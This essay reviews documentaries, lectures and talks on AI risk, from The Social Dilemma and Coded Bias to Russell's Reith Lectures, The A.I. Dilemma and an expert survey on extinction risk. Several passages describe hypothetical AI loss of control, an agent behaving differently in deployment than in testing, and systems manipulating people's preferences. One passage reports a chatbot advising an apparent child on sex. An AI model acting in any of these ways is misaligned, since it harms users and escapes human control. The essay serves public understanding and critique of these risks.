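Reviews of *Do You Trust This Computer?* were mildly favourable. Rotten Tomatoes counts nine of 13 as positive, a score of 69 per cent. The Hollywood Reporter's reviewer found the film more thoughtful than some of its predecessors. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘Do You Trust This Computer?’ lays out a scary case* (2018), Noel Murray called it a lively introduction to probably the most important public issue of our time, but also "breezy to a fault". The Village Voice's reviewer thought it went no deeper than the Sunday papers.

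The harshest review, Vice's *‘Do You Trust This Computer’ Is a Documentary That Taught Me Nothing*, criticized Paine for letting people who were building AI discuss its dangers as if they had no part in them. This was a better criticism than that the film was shallow. Paine gave plenty of time to Rana el Kaliouby, whose company Affectiva made software that reads emotions, and showed her teaching schoolchildren about it, but he left out that the company was developing the technology to sell advertising. Sean Gourley, who ran an AI company, predicted that machines would displace millions of workers, and Paine didn't ask him about his own part in that. The film ends with a caption saying that AI is a multibillion-dollar industry with almost no regulations. As Vice's reviewer pointed out, Paine could have asked any of his interviewees what the regulations should be.

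Paine wrote in August that "awareness and outcry" were making a difference. He cited the campaign by Google employees against Maven (a Pentagon project that applied AI to drone targeting), a new privacy law in California, and a pledge by 160 companies not to make lethal autonomous weapons. He didn't say that his film had caused any of this, and it can't have started the Google protest, which the New York Times reported the day before the premiere. The pledge came from the Future of Life Institute, which appears in the film but had been campaigning on such weapons since 2015.

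### *iHuman* and *The Truth About Killer Robots*

Tonje Hessen Schei's *iHuman* (2019), a Norwegian film that opened at Amsterdam's documentary festival, has several of the same speakers, including Russell, Tegmark and the psychologist Michal Kosinski. Schei was more interested than Paine in surveillance and in who would hold power. Her most valuable interview was with Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, who said that AI could create infinitely stable dictatorships. Musk had given a similar warning, but Sutskever was building the technology. In footage that the Guardian released as a short film in 2023, Sutskever compares our future position to that of animals, which we don't consult before building a motorway. Few people outside the field knew of him in 2019, and *iHuman* played mainly at festivals.

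Maxim Pozdorovkin's *The Truth About Killer Robots* (2018) begins with deaths that had already happened. It covers a robot that killed a man at a Volkswagen plant in 2015, a Tesla that drove into a white lorry, and the Dallas police's use of a robot to deliver a bomb to a sniper. The deaths resulted from ordinary failures or from people using the machines to kill. None of the machines was especially intelligent, so they are weak evidence about superintelligence, but the cases are good evidence that people already trust machines in dangerous places.

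### *Coded Bias* and the Gender Shades test

Shalini Kantayya's *Coded Bias*, which opened at the Sundance festival in January 2020, starts with a failure of face-detection software. The software didn't detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, until she put on a white mask.

Because one person's experience with one program could be bad luck, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial systems that classify people in photographs as men or women. The systems came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They first found that 79.6 per cent of the people in one existing collection of test photographs and 86.2 per cent in another had lighter skin, so a system could do badly on darker faces and still get an excellent score on either collection.

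So Buolamwini and Gebru built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their mix of skin types and their high proportion of women in parliament. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and they called the three lightest types "lighter" and the rest "darker". In April and May 2017 they ran every portrait through the three systems. The table gives the percentage of faces each system got wrong.

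| System | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

IBM's system misclassified about 94 of roughly 271 darker-skinned women as men, and made about one mistake among roughly 385 lighter-skinned men. A customer who knew only that the system was 88 per cent accurate overall would not have known about this difference.

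Buolamwini and Gebru considered whether photo quality explained the gap, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. They repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, whose parliament had consistent pictures and a wide range of skin types, and found the same pattern. Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women there and made no errors on the other groups. The check is less decisive because only about 27 of the South African members were lighter-skinned women, but it makes poor photography an unlikely explanation for the whole gap.

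Skin colour alone doesn't explain the results either. Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned ones. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the systems' training data may have lacked certain facial shapes, or styles of hair and dress, that go along with darker skin. The test also measured only how well the systems told men from women, which is narrower than many viewers of *Coded Bias* may have assumed. Matching a face to a police database is a different task, and so is detecting a face at all, which was the failure with the mask. Bad results on one task are a good reason to test the others, and Buolamwini and Gebru called for that work.

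In a 2019 follow-up, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points at the three companies in the first test. Amazon and Kairos, which that test hadn't covered, got 31 and 23 per cent of these women's faces wrong. The comparison suggests that publicly naming the companies helped reduce their error rates.

A wider campaign led to restrictions on the use of face recognition. In May 2019, San Francisco barred its own agencies from using the technology, and Buolamwini testified about it to a committee of the House of Representatives. In June 2020, after a police officer murdered George Floyd, IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its system for a year, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell to American police until there was a federal law. Buolamwini's research and lobbying arguably deserve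 some of the credit. The film deserves much less, because only festival audiences had seen it by then. American public television showed it in March 2021, and Netflix released it the following month.

### *The Social Dilemma* and its three men

Jeff Orlowski's *The Social Dilemma* reached Netflix on 9 September 2020, when much of its potential audience was stuck at home. The film argues that social networks, which are free and earn their income from advertisements, make more money when people stay longer. An algorithm records what each user watches, clicks and lingers over, shows the item it predicts will hold that user's attention next, and corrects its predictions based on the result. If outrage or conspiracy theories hold attention, the algorithm will learn to spread them without anyone programming it to do so.

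This is hard to film, so Orlowski hired actors. A fictional family struggles with its phones while three men in a control room, all played by Vincent Kartheiser, decide what the teenage son will see. The film's main speaker is Tristan Harris (unrelated to Sam Harris), a former design ethicist at Google who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology. He explained the three characters in an interview with Kantrowitz (2020), *‘Social Dilemma’ Star Tristan Harris Responds to Criticisms of the Film*. One works on engagement, keeping the user scrolling, another on advertising, making each session as profitable as possible, and the third on growth. According to Tristan Harris, Facebook users left to themselves ended up with about 150 friends, so the company built a system to suggest more, and such systems favour the people most likely to bring a user back.

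In the film, Tristan Harris connects this to the older argument about AI. He says that people who worried about AI were waiting for machines to overtake human strengths, and missed the much earlier moment when machines learned to exploit human weaknesses. A feed that maximises attention is a working example of a system with the wrong goal, used by billions of people, and viewers could check the claim against their own experience. But it illustrates only part of the argument for existential risk, since a feed doesn't resist being switched off. When Harris called the business model "a kind of existential threat", he meant a threat to democracy.

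Reports of the audience for *The Social Dilemma* all use the figure 38 million but disagree about what it measures. *Jeff Orlowski and “The Social Dilemma”* (Armentrout, 2022) reports 38 million people in the first month, while Screen Daily reports 38 million viewers in the first two months. The figure matches Netflix's count of households that watched at least two minutes in the first four weeks, so it measures neither people nor complete viewings. Even if only one household in four finished the film, that would be 9.5 million households, nearly seven times the producers' figure for *Do You Trust This Computer?*. The film won two Emmys in 2021, for writing and editing, and received a Bafta nomination.

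### Facebook's rebuttal

Facebook replied with a seven-point document, *What ‘The Social Dilemma’ Gets Wrong* (2020), which accused Orlowski of burying the substance in sensationalism. It also complained, fairly, that he included nobody who still worked at the companies. Most of his insiders had left years before. A commentary from the Hoover Institution adds that all but one of the speakers attacked social media, and that the film displayed credentials only for the critics.

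On addiction, Facebook said that it doesn't reward its News Feed teams for increasing the time people spend. Its example was a 2018 change to the feed to favour "meaningful social interactions", which reduced use by 50 million hours a day, or about two minutes for each of its roughly 1.4 billion daily users. The change shows that the company would give up some time, but not that it had stopped optimising for engagement, because comments and shares are engagement too. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal documents in which Facebook's own researchers warned that the change was rewarding outrage.

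The company said that it doesn't sell personal information or tell advertisers who has seen their advertisements. The film's more careful speakers didn't accuse it of doing so. Jaron Lanier, who had dismissed the superintelligence debate as a kind of religion, says in the film that what is sold is a slight change in the user's behaviour. An advertiser can buy such a change without learning the user's name.

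Facebook removed over 22 million posts for hate speech in the second quarter of 2020 and found more than 94 per cent of them before any user complained. The 94 per cent is a share of the posts Facebook removed, so it does not show how many it missed. The previous quarter's total was 9.6 million, and the increase could mean better detection, more hate speech or both.

In its rebuttal, Facebook also pointed out that Netflix uses an algorithm to decide who should see *The Social Dilemma*. Mike Masnick of Techdirt likewise objected that the film never mentions its distributor's own recommendation system, and Pixel Envy (2020) repeated the objection. The omission is real, but it is no defence of Facebook. In *Netflix’s The Social Dilemma highlights the problem with social media*, Barnet and Bossio (2020) thought that Orlowski had described the harvesting of personal data fairly accurately but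 had no adequate solution, and that Facebook's response was misleading.

### Did the feeds cause the harm?

The most important criticism came from people with no stake in Facebook. Orlowski presents social media as a cause of loneliness, self-harm among girls, political polarisation and conspiracy theories. In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt objects that he asserted causation as a fact, despite inconclusive research and many other possible causes. (Her main target was *The A.I. Dilemma*, a presentation that Tristan Harris gave with Aza Raskin in 2023.)

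The difficulty is easy to see with teenagers. Rates of self-harm among American girls rose during the years in which smartphones spread, and girls who use social media heavily tend to be unhappier. But unhappiness may lead girls to use their phones more, or something else may have changed in the same years. Amy Orben, a psychologist, reanalysed data from a paper that linked screen time to depression and suicide. She found that small changes in the method greatly changed the result, and she says in Scientific American's *Social Media Has Not Destroyed a Generation* that the effects were "actually tiny".

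Her side hasn't won the argument either. *Why Three Studies by Vuorre and Przybylski Should Not Be Used*, a commentary in the journal Clinical Psychological Science, criticizes three papers that people often cite as evidence of no harm. Two of its objections are that the papers lump together different groups and technologies and that Meta, Facebook's parent company, helped design one of the studies. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) concludes that the research as a whole raises concern but has produced no consensus about causes.

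Experiments avoid some of these problems. In 2018, a team led by the economist Hunt Allcott paid Facebook users to stay off the site for four weeks before the American midterm elections. On average, they became slightly happier and less polarised on policy, and knew less about the news. The results, published before Netflix released the film, support a modest version of Orlowski's claim, though four weeks away from one site can't show how a decade of feeds affected a whole society.

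Kantrowitz pressed Tristan Harris on this repeatedly. Harris agreed that there were other causes, including inequality, drug addiction and the loss of public spaces, and denied that the film blamed everything on social media. But he called social media "a dominant force" in the rise of conspiracy thinking. His best evidence was an internal Facebook finding that 64 per cent of the people who joined extremist groups did so because of the company's recommendations. This damaging figure makes Facebook partly responsible, but showing that the algorithm favours extremism would also require knowing what share of the people who join other groups, such as gardening groups, do so because of recommendations. If that share were also 64 per cent, the system would be promoting groups of every kind. Tristan Harris himself said that recommendations produced more than 70 per cent of all viewing time on YouTube.

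He conceded more about the film's style. Critics had complained that three men plotting in a control room replaced one conspiracy theory with another. He answered that the men were meant to represent amoral algorithms and that nobody had claimed there was a cabal, but he accepted the objection to the actors as "a fair critique" and pointed out that he wasn't the director. He also said that his line about "checkmate on humanity" came from a passage on deepfakes that Orlowski had cut. Raicu, in *The Social Dilemma is a half missed opportunity*, thought the control-room scenes were misleading, because the experts explain on screen that algorithms can do terrible things without ill intent, while the drama shows three human beings who clearly have it.

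Orlowski defended the film at a documentary festival in Copenhagen, saying that film "can only do so much" and that the nuance had to come from the conversation afterwards, according to Screen Daily. His company therefore ran an impact campaign, a programme of discussion materials and lobbying meant to get viewers involved. The Center for Humane Technology offered a discussion guide again in 2026, for *The AI Doc*. But most of Orlowski's millions of viewers will have seen only the film, so discussion could not make up for everything it left out.

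### Experts, victims and remedies

Paine relied on people who build AI or write about its future, and nobody could yet check their predictions. Kantayya's experts had tested the systems from outside, and other researchers could repeat the tests. Orlowski's film is about present harm, but its casting is closer to Paine's. He told WBUR (2020) that he wanted former employees because they gave the message "credibility and validation". Tristan Harris acknowledged that many researchers, especially black women and other women of colour, had raised the alarm long before the insiders did. At the Copenhagen festival the human rights lawyer Nani Jansen Reventlow told Orlowski that his film had a white, privileged, Silicon Valley perspective and left out online harassment and governments that use the platforms against activists. He agreed that it was an insider's view and said he would have drawn on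 Safiya Noble's work on racism in search engines if he had known of it.

The choice of experts affected who appeared as a victim. In the films about superintelligence, the victims are everyone at some future date, so there is no specific person to interview. Orlowski presents the viewers as victims and uses a fictional family to represent them. *Coded Bias* includes real victims, such as a 14-year-old boy whom London police stopped and searched after a face-recognition system misidentified him, and Brooklyn tenants whose landlord wanted to put face recognition at the doors of their building.

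Remedies are also much easier to propose for harms that have already happened. Paine's film ends with its caption about regulation but names no specific regulation to support. *The Social Dilemma* gives advice during the credits, such as turning off notifications, which some critics took to be all the film proposed. Raicu disagreed, because the insiders also call for laws and say that the platforms are responsible. She read the tips as self-defence in the meantime. Neither the film nor its speakers settle what the laws should require. The people in *Coded Bias* ask for things that a particular official or company could grant, such as an end to police use of face recognition. The Brooklyn tenants succeeded in November 2019, two months before the premiere, when the landlord dropped the plan.

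## Broadcast lecture series on AI from 2021

Stuart Russell appears in *Do You Trust This Computer?* and *iHuman* only in excerpts their directors chose, but in December 2021 the BBC broadcast his Reith Lectures, *Living with Artificial Intelligence*, as four radio programmes of nearly an hour each. The Reith Lectures have run almost every year since 1948, and Russell was the first computer scientist to give them, according to *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021), an announcement from CHAI, the research centre he founded at Berkeley. In UKRI's *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021), Russell says that AI is everywhere in the media, yet "the opportunities for in-depth explanation are few".

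### What Russell meant by intelligence

Russell opened the first lecture, "The biggest event in human history", with a definition of intelligence that he said AI researchers had borrowed from the 1950s. By this definition, people are intelligent to the extent that they can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. Researchers applied it to machines, with people supplying the objectives. Russell calls this the standard model of AI, and he had already criticised it at TED. He gave social media as a present-day case of what goes wrong, an example that Church Times' *Radio review* (2021) found persuasive.

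McCarty (2021), in *Russell on "Living with artificial intelligence"*, an email to a discussion group for humanities scholars, objected that Russell's definition of intelligence leaves out many kinds that people treasure and redefines human beings in terms that suit machines. He considered accepting this a greater danger than any Russell had hinted at. Schaffer (2021), replying under the same title, asked whether his drill press was intelligent, since it could be expected to make a hole in a piece of wood.

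In an interview soon after the lectures, which Pomeroy published in *The promises and perils of AI*, Russell says that AI researchers study agents, meaning anything that perceives and then acts. A thermostat is a very simple agent, and he doesn't mind whether anybody calls it AI. This answers the drill press example, because a drill press perceives nothing and so isn't an agent. McCarty's objection is harder to answer as a point about people, but Russell's warning doesn't depend on answering it. A machine that is good only at achieving objectives can still do great harm if it has a bad one.

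The lecture also discussed Alan Turing, who told an audience in Manchester in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), an essay that covers much of the same ground, estimates the economic incentive to develop AI despite such a risk. Suppose that AI gave everyone on Earth the living standard of a person at the 88th percentile in the United States. World output would rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the extra $674 trillion a year is worth 674 ÷ 0.05, or about $13,500 trillion, today. Phasing the gains in over twenty years halves that sum, but it is still far more than anyone has invested in AI. Russell concluded that the momentum "appears unstoppable".

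### Weapons, and the complaint that the lecture was one-sided

The BBC recorded the warfare lecture in Manchester in November 2021. Russell discussed weapons that locate, select and attack people without human supervision. These weapons don't need to be very intelligent. His main worry, which he had also raised in Paine's film, was that one person could launch any number of them.

Russell gave figures for this in June 2023, when he testified to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee. He guessed that a small autonomous weapon might eventually cost as little as a landmine, about £6 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). A million would then cost £6 million, and the attacker could choose victims by ethnicity, sex or age. He expected such weapons to spread as rifles do.

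Listeners disagreed about how close this was. *AI in Warfare* (Day, 2022) reports a discussion of the lecture among a group of mostly Bristol researchers. Some thought Russell had presented tiny, cheap killer robots as a current reality, when the ones on sale were much larger and more expensive. Others found his account a reasonable projection.

Russell had some grounds for impatience with people who said autonomous weapons were far off. In 2017 he and some students made *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of small drones that hunt individuals. According to *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, a summary on a socialist website, Russian commentators dismissed the technology as 30 years away, and a Turkish firm built such a weapon three weeks later. Turkey's ambassador has since denied that this drone, the Kargu, was ever autonomous. Russell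 told the Lords that he had kept copies of the original advertisements, which described the drone as capable of autonomous hits on human targets using face recognition. The advertisements are evidence of the maker's claims, but they don't prove that the drone could do this.

The most detailed criticism came from Keith Scott of De Montfort University in *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*. He complains that the BBC promised a lecture on the future role of AI in warfare but broadcast a case against one kind of weapon, made by a leading campaigner against it. Russell said nothing about supply lines, maintenance, battle planning or sifting data from sensors, all of which Scott expects to matter sooner than killer robots. Scott also timed the programme and found that Russell spoke for 42 minutes 41 seconds, or 74 per cent of it.

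According to Scott's timings, ten audience members spoke during the questions, for a total of 7 minutes 11 seconds. Three had senior jobs in defence: an air commodore at the Ministry of Defence, the head of the AI laboratory at the government's defence research agency, and a director at Fujitsu's defence business. Those three spoke for 4 minutes 43 seconds, about two-thirds of the audience's time. So the BBC invited people with the expertise that Scott found missing, but gave them too little time to make a different case. A lecturer is entitled to do most of the talking, and Scott's point about the title is stronger.

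Scott also took Russell to be saying that all research in the field must stop, and called this arguably naive because adversaries would carry on. Russell addressed this point in his evidence to the Lords, although he was answering peers and not Scott. Citing his Reith lecture, he said that he wasn't questioning the morality of defence research in general, and that people whose taxes pay soldiers to risk death can hardly refuse to help protect them. He wanted to ban the mass production of the physical weapons and thought that trying to contain the software was probably futile.

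Russell thinks Scott's side of the debate has the argument about adversaries backwards. He calls it the "sole ownership fallacy" to assume that only one's own forces and their allies will have autonomous weapons. He argues that if enemies and terrorists have them too, the weapons won't keep soldiers out of harm's way, and a treaty is in everybody's interest. He suggests putting a physical gap between the onboard computer and the firing circuit of piloted drones, so that nobody could make them autonomous with a software update. That would make cheating harder, but inspectors would still need access to the factories.

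### Work after general-purpose AI

The third lecture was about jobs. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted "technological unemployment", but for a long time many economists thought it impossible, because cheaper production makes people richer and they spend the money on other things. Russell answered with the example of a paintbrush, which also appears in his book *Human Compatible*. If the only brush were a single hair wide, painting a house would cost so much that nobody would employ a house painter. Wider brushes lower the price and create thousands of jobs. With rollers, spray guns and finally robots, the price keeps falling, but the number of houses is limited, so fewer painters are needed. Economists who looked only at the early stages would conclude that better tools always create work.

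The paintbrush example covers only one trade, and painters who lose their jobs may find work in another. To address that objection, Russell asked Pomeroy's listeners to imagine that technology made a twin of every person on Earth, more cheerful, less hungover and willing to work for nothing. He thought nobody would keep their job. Unlike earlier inventions, the twins would leave people no other trade to move to.

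Russell expected one exception, which was work that consists of looking after each other. People may keep an advantage there because they know what it is like to hit a thumb with a hammer or lose a parent. Much of this work pays badly now. He contrasted a babysitter on $5 an hour with an orthopaedic surgeon on $5,000, and attributed the difference to how much more we know about mending legs than about bringing up children. Changing that would take decades of research and a different kind of schooling. He said he knew of no near-term solution other than redistribution.

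Russell also connected work to a passive way of losing control. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people hand the running of their civilisation to a machine and forget how it works, though nobody built it with a bad goal and it doesn't resist anyone. Russell told Pomeroy that humanity has kept its knowledge alive through about a trillion person-years of teaching and learning, and that people may stop bothering once machines can do everything. Speakers with three minutes, or even eighteen, nearly always leave out this kind of loss of control.

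Adrian Hilton, who directs an AI institute at Surrey, criticized the lecture on the day of its broadcast. In the University of Surrey's *Teamwork between people and machines crucial to future of AI* (2021), he says Russell assumed that we will lose control to machines, when we can design systems that leave the final decision to people. Russell agrees that we can, and spent his last lecture on how to do it. But good design wouldn't by itself prevent the decline in Forster's story, because people might give up the final decision voluntarily.

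### The ocean and the missing oxygen

The series gave Russell more time to develop his examples. In one, he imagined asking a very capable AI to fix ocean acidification. The AI finds a catalytic reaction that works extremely well but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone suffocates over several hours.

Most people's first response to a story like this is that somebody should have worded the request more carefully. A TED speaker usually has to move on at that point, but when Pomeroy asked Russell about the example, Russell tried rewording the request. If the machine is told to leave the oxygen alone, its next plan may poison the fish, and if it is then told to protect the fish, the plan after that may kill the seaweed.

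A rough calculation suggests why the list is hard to finish. Suppose a plan on this scale could affect 500 things people care about, and the designers have a 99 per cent chance of remembering each one. The chance that they remember all of them is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 per cent. Many omissions would do no harm, because the plan might never affect what they forgot. But a more capable machine can consider more drastic plans, which affect more things.

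Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), by a writer who attended the first lecture, cites a well-known objection to such scenarios from the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker finds it absurd that people could be clever enough to build such a machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, or that the machine could be brilliant and still misunderstand what they wanted.

The machine in Russell's example could fully understand that people need oxygen and still follow an objective that doesn't mention it. Pinker's point about testing is stronger, since a trial in a sealed tank would reveal the missing oxygen. Tests help less with a system that behaves differently in use than in the trial, like the agent that kept going to the coin's old location.

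Russell based his own remedy on how people handle requests. Someone sent out for coffee who finds that it costs 13 euros a cup will probably come back and ask. A house painter asks before taking down the drainpipes. They do this because they know they don't know everything the customer cares about. A machine built on the three principles from his TED talk would be uncertain in the same way, so it would ask before changing the atmosphere. Russell contrasted this with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which the European Union had asked him about making into law. A self-driving car that obeyed the first law, never to harm a human being, would never leave the garage, because no car can guarantee safety on a motorway.

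Social media, the example Russell began with, is the hardest case for the proposal. *The Social Dilemma* had already described feeds that learn what holds each user's attention. Russell goes further and says that the best way to get clicks in the long run is to change people gradually until they are easier to predict. He admits that his evidence is limited to mathematical models and some suggestive data, because the companies don't share the rest. But a machine whose only aim was to satisfy human preferences could likewise alter those preferences until they were easy to satisfy.

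A rule against changing anyone's preferences wouldn't work, since reading a newspaper changes them. We approve of how a university changes people and disapprove of how a cult does, and Russell said nobody has a good account of the difference. I think this is the largest gap in the proposal, because asking permission offers little protection if the machine has already changed the preferences of the person it asks.

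Russell ended fairly hopefully. He expected companies to see that accidents would cost them dearly, and wanted codes of conduct to stop them from racing to be first. A columnist for APC, an international internet rights network, thought he was too optimistic about cooperation, given the rivalry between the United States and China and how little say poorer countries have. Russell is gloomier about enforcement in his essay, where he argues that somebody who wanted to take over the world could deploy an unsafe system, and that our record against malicious software is not encouraging.

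His technical forecast has held up less well than his warning. In the same essay, he expected AI to move within a decade from relying on deep learning alone back towards logic and probability. ChatGPT appeared within a year of the lectures, and deep learning has driven most of the progress since. Developers now train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which resembles Russell's idea of learning preferences from behaviour. However, this training does not guarantee that a chatbot will be uncertain about those preferences, and Russell's proposal relied on that uncertainty to make the machine ask before acting.

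### Wooldridge's Christmas Lectures

Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, gave the 2023 Royal Institution Christmas Lectures, an annual BBC television series. The series is for viewers aged 11 to 17, according to the University of Oxford, and Wooldridge wanted to help them navigate AI, the "most hyped" area of science, with confidence. His three programmes, *The Truth about AI*, began on BBC Four on 26 December, according to The Open University's *Watch this year’s Royal Institution Christmas Lectures*.

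Russell had to make his case on radio with stories about coffee and oceans, but Wooldridge could use visual demonstrations. AIhub's *The Truth about AI* (2024) describes hands-on examples in which audience members helped explain how machines learn. Wooldridge covered how AI works in the first programme and where people already use it in the second, then turned to the large dangers in the third, "The future of AI: dream or a nightmare?"

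The Open University's *The Royal Institution Xmas Lectures 2023* lists several topics from the lectures, including whether AI in charge of weapons could start wars by accident and put our survival at risk, how the audience felt about kicking a robot dog, and whether AI can ever truly be like us. The danger in the weapons question comes from people giving a machine too much authority, so it is closer to Russell's lecture on warfare than to the ocean example. A teenager can understand it without first accepting that superintelligence is possible.

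The Royal Institution's *The truth about Artificial Intelligence to be revealed in CHRISTMAS LECTURES* (2023) reports that the series gets 3 million views a year on BBC Four and the BBC's streaming service. That is about a million for each of three programmes. The Institution published the figure before Wooldridge's lectures were broadcast, so it describes the series' usual audience, not his.

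## The A.I. Dilemma and its survey statistic, 2023

On 9 March 2023, five days before OpenAI released GPT-4, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave a talk called *The A.I. Dilemma* to a private gathering in San Francisco. The two co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, and Harris was the main speaker in *The Social Dilemma*. Harris told the audience that half of AI researchers believe there is a "10% or greater chance that humans go extinct from our inability to control AI". Within weeks the figure had reached newspapers and network television. It came from a real survey, but Harris overstated what the survey had found.

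### Social media as "first contact"

The guests were technologists and decision-makers with influence over large language models, according to the video description in Lifeboat Foundation's *The A.I. Dilemma*. Harris and Raskin also showed their slides to heads of institutions and media organisations in New York and Washington, as they explain in the notes to a podcast version, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023). In an undated page about the talk's influence, also titled *The AI Dilemma*, the Center reports 3.6 million views and claims, without offering evidence, that the talk encouraged safety teams inside AI companies to push harder.

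In the transcript published by The Singju Post, Harris and Raskin call social media humanity's "first contact" with AI. They blame its feeds for addiction, polarisation and a breakdown of democracy. They describe language models as the second contact, in which companies would compete for intimacy, each trying to make its chatbot the one a user confides in.

Researchers still dispute how much of that harm social media caused, but the comparison's point about timing doesn't depend on the answer. By the time people understood the problems with social media, teenagers' friendships, news organisations and election campaigns all relied on it, which made it very hard to regulate. Harris and Raskin wanted governments to act on language models before the same thing happened.

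Their best evidence that companies were moving too fast was an experiment with Snapchat's new chatbot. Raskin posed as a 13-year-old planning a trip with someone 18 years older, and the chatbot suggested candles or music to make the child's first sexual experience special.

Harris and Raskin said that they hadn't come to talk about the "AGI apocalypse". Raskin briefly described it as a machine that improves itself and then grants a wish in some disastrous way, called it a real concern and moved on. The transcript in Touch the Future's *The Ai Dilemma* shows that they still cited the extinction figure near the start and again near the end, and that the published video opens with it. Viewers therefore heard how worried researchers were about extinction, but very little about the reasons for that worry.

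### What the models had learned

Much of the talk was about abilities that language models develop without being trained for them. Harris and Raskin said that as developers made models larger, the models repeatedly failed at arithmetic and then suddenly could do it. They also described models that were trained on text in many languages but trained to answer questions only in English. Above a certain size, they said, these models began answering questions in Persian, and nobody knew why.

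The jump in arithmetic may partly result from how researchers mark the tests. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets no credit unless every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 3 per cent (0.5 to the power of 5). At 80 per cent accuracy per digit the score rises to 33 per cent, and at 95 per cent to 77 per cent. The underlying skill has improved steadily, but the score seems to jump. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford made this argument in a paper a few weeks after the talk. Their explanation makes the jumps less mysterious, though developers still couldn't say in advance which useful skills the next model would have.

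Harris and Raskin went further in their claims about theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else is thinking. They said that GPT models had reached the level of a seven-year-old in January 2022 and almost that of a nine-year-old by November. The ages match those in a paper by the psychologist Michal Kosinski, who had given the models written versions of tests for children. In one, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to predict what she will think is inside. Another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, soon found that small changes to the tests made the model fail. When he made the bag transparent, it still predicted that she would expect chocolate. Passing a test that children pass at about nine is therefore much weaker evidence that the models had a nine-year-old's capacity for strategy.

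The claim about chemistry was the least careful. Harris and Raskin said that the models had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry", and that more than 100 million people could now learn to make nerve gas from supplies at Home Depot. The models had learned from text that includes a great deal of chemistry, so it isn't surprising that they knew some. Answering research questions well is also very different from guiding a novice through making a chemical weapon. The worry was reasonable, and large developers now test for this kind of help before they release a model, but Harris and Raskin presented the danger as something that had already happened.

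Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had also criticized *The Social Dilemma*, attacked the talk in Techdirt. She argued that terms like "Gollem-class AIs", which Harris and Raskin took from the clay figure that comes to life in Jewish folklore, lead people to overestimate what machines can do. She also warned against repeating Google's claim that a model had learned Bengali without training, since its training data included Bengali. That criticism applies less well to Harris and Raskin's Persian example, because they had said the model had already seen many languages.

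Some of their other statements were too strong. They said there was "no research" on aligning models in the longer term, although Stuart Russell had been publishing such research for years. They also predicted that 2024 would be the last human election, after which whoever had the most computing power would win. They were more accurate about the speed of progress. In 2021, professional forecasters had expected AI to score 52 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems in four years, but AI reached that score in less than one.

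### A slower release

Harris and Raskin asked companies to slow the public release of large language models while continuing their research. They wanted developers to show that a product was safe, as makers of drugs and aircraft must, instead of leaving the public to prove that it was dangerous. They also passed on suggestions that companies should know who is using their models and be liable for damage if a model leaks. Facebook had recently released a model to researchers, and within days somebody had posted it on the message board 4chan. Harris and Raskin cited this leak to argue that a slower release would also slow China, whose developers often built on American work.

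They also wanted a televised discussion among safety experts, civic leaders and the heads of the AI companies. Their model was *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that they said 100 million Americans had watched. The broadcaster followed it with a live panel of officials, scientists and writers.

Releasing AI systems more slowly, as Harris and Raskin proposed, would help with scams, deepfakes and chatbots that give bad advice to children. It would do much less to prevent extinction, because a system that people cannot control could be dangerous inside a laboratory before its release. The survey figure about extinction was therefore a poor argument for their proposal.

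### From 4,271 researchers to 81

The figure came from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, emailed about 4,271 people who had published at either of two major machine-learning conferences in 2021. Of these, 738 answered at least part of the survey, a response rate of 17 per cent. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave many of the questions only to random groups of respondents.

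AI Impacts asked one group of respondents what probability they put on "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question had no time limit. It drew 162 answers, from 22 per cent of the survey's respondents and about 4 per cent of the people contacted. The median answer was 10 per cent. According to Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, 81 of the 162 gave 10 per cent or more.

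The "half of AI researchers" were 81 people. They hadn't necessarily predicted extinction, because someone who expected humanity to survive but remain permanently under the rule of machines could have given the same answer.

AI Impacts asked a different group about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, and the median of their 149 answers was 5 per cent. It also planned to ask all respondents a broader question about AI's overall impact, on the assumption that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Forty-eight per cent of them gave the worst outcome at least a 10 per cent chance, and 25 per cent gave it no chance.

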